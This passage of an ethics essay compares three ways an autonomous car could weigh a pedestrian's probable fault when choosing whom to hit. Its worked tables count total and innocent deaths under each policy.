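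Fault can also count after the crash, when there is time for a hearing. A court might reduce Lena's compensation because it finds she stepped out carelessly, and a higher court could correct that finding if it was wrong. The German government's bill requires a car's keeper to store data about accidents and near misses, including position, speed and weather. The required data doesn't include camera images, so it might not show why she was in the road.

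### A car that is 70% sure

Suppose the software estimates a 70% chance that Lena is at fault. It puts the chance that her signal was red at 90%, and about 78% of the people who cross there on red have no good excuse (0.9 × 0.78 ≈ 0.70). The car can check the signal, but the 78% is a statistic about other pedestrians, much like the one about van der Vossen's crowd of attackers.

A designer could have the car treat this information in three ways:

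- *Ignore fault.* The car takes the path less likely to kill someone, and picks at random if the risks are equal.
- *Break ties.* The car does the same, unless the two risks are within two percentage points of each other. It then steers at the person who is probably at fault.
- *Discount the risk.* The car multiplies Lena's risk by 1 − 0.7 × *d*, where *d* is the discount that certain fault would justify. If *d* is 0.5, her risk counts for 65% of its real size.

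The table shows what happens in a hundred such crashes, with *d* at 0.5, if Lena is equally likely to die whether or not she is at fault. She counts as innocent in the 30% of cases where she is not at fault.

| Chance of death if hit | Policy | Whom the car hits | Deaths | Innocent deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena 40%, Paul 40% | Ignore fault | Each half the time | 40 | 26 |
| | Break ties | Lena | 40 | 12 |
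| | Discount | Lena | 40 | 12 |
| Lena 60%, Paul 40% | Ignore fault | Paul | 40 | 40 |
| | Break ties | Paul | 40 | 40 |
| | Discount | Lena | 60 | 18 |

When the risks are equal, using fault to break the tie causes no additional deaths and cuts innocent deaths by more than half. Ignoring fault is harder to defend here, unless one thinks the car's estimate is worthless or unfair to people like the old man caught by the signal. A lottery is a compromise. If the car applied Kauppinen's 4/5 chance when Lena was at fault and an even chance when she wasn't, it would steer at her 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 71% of the time. About 20 innocent people would die, but Lena would keep some chance of escaping.

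When Lena is in more danger than Paul, discounting saves 22 innocent people, but 42 who crossed carelessly die instead. Whether this is an improvement depends on *d*. If *d* is 0.5, two careless pedestrians matter as much as one careful one, and few people would apply that discount to someone glancing at a phone. Kauppinen's verdict on the three students requires a *d* above two-thirds, since their three lives together must count for less than Sven's.

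A *d* of 0.1 seems closer to the real size of Lena's fault. The car would then count her risk at 93% of its actual value, and would steer at her only if her chance of dying was below about 43% when Paul's was 40%. That is nearly the same as using fault only to break ties. For small faults, then, a designer gains little from discounting, and with tie-breaking nobody has to decide how much a careless person's life is worth. Discounting matters more in a case like one of Kauppinen's, in which two people deliberately push a third in front of a car, but the car would have to be much more than 70% sure who had pushed whom.

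All three policies recommend the same action if the car has another way out. Suppose it could scrape along a crash barrier, with a 5% chance of killing its passenger, who has a seat belt and an airbag. Lena's 40% risk still counts as 26% after the discount, so the car should take the barrier whether or not she is at fault. Slowing down before the bend would also help. Breaking a tie between the two risks only changes who dies, whereas a lower speed that cut both from 40% to 10% would save thirty lives in a hundred crashes.
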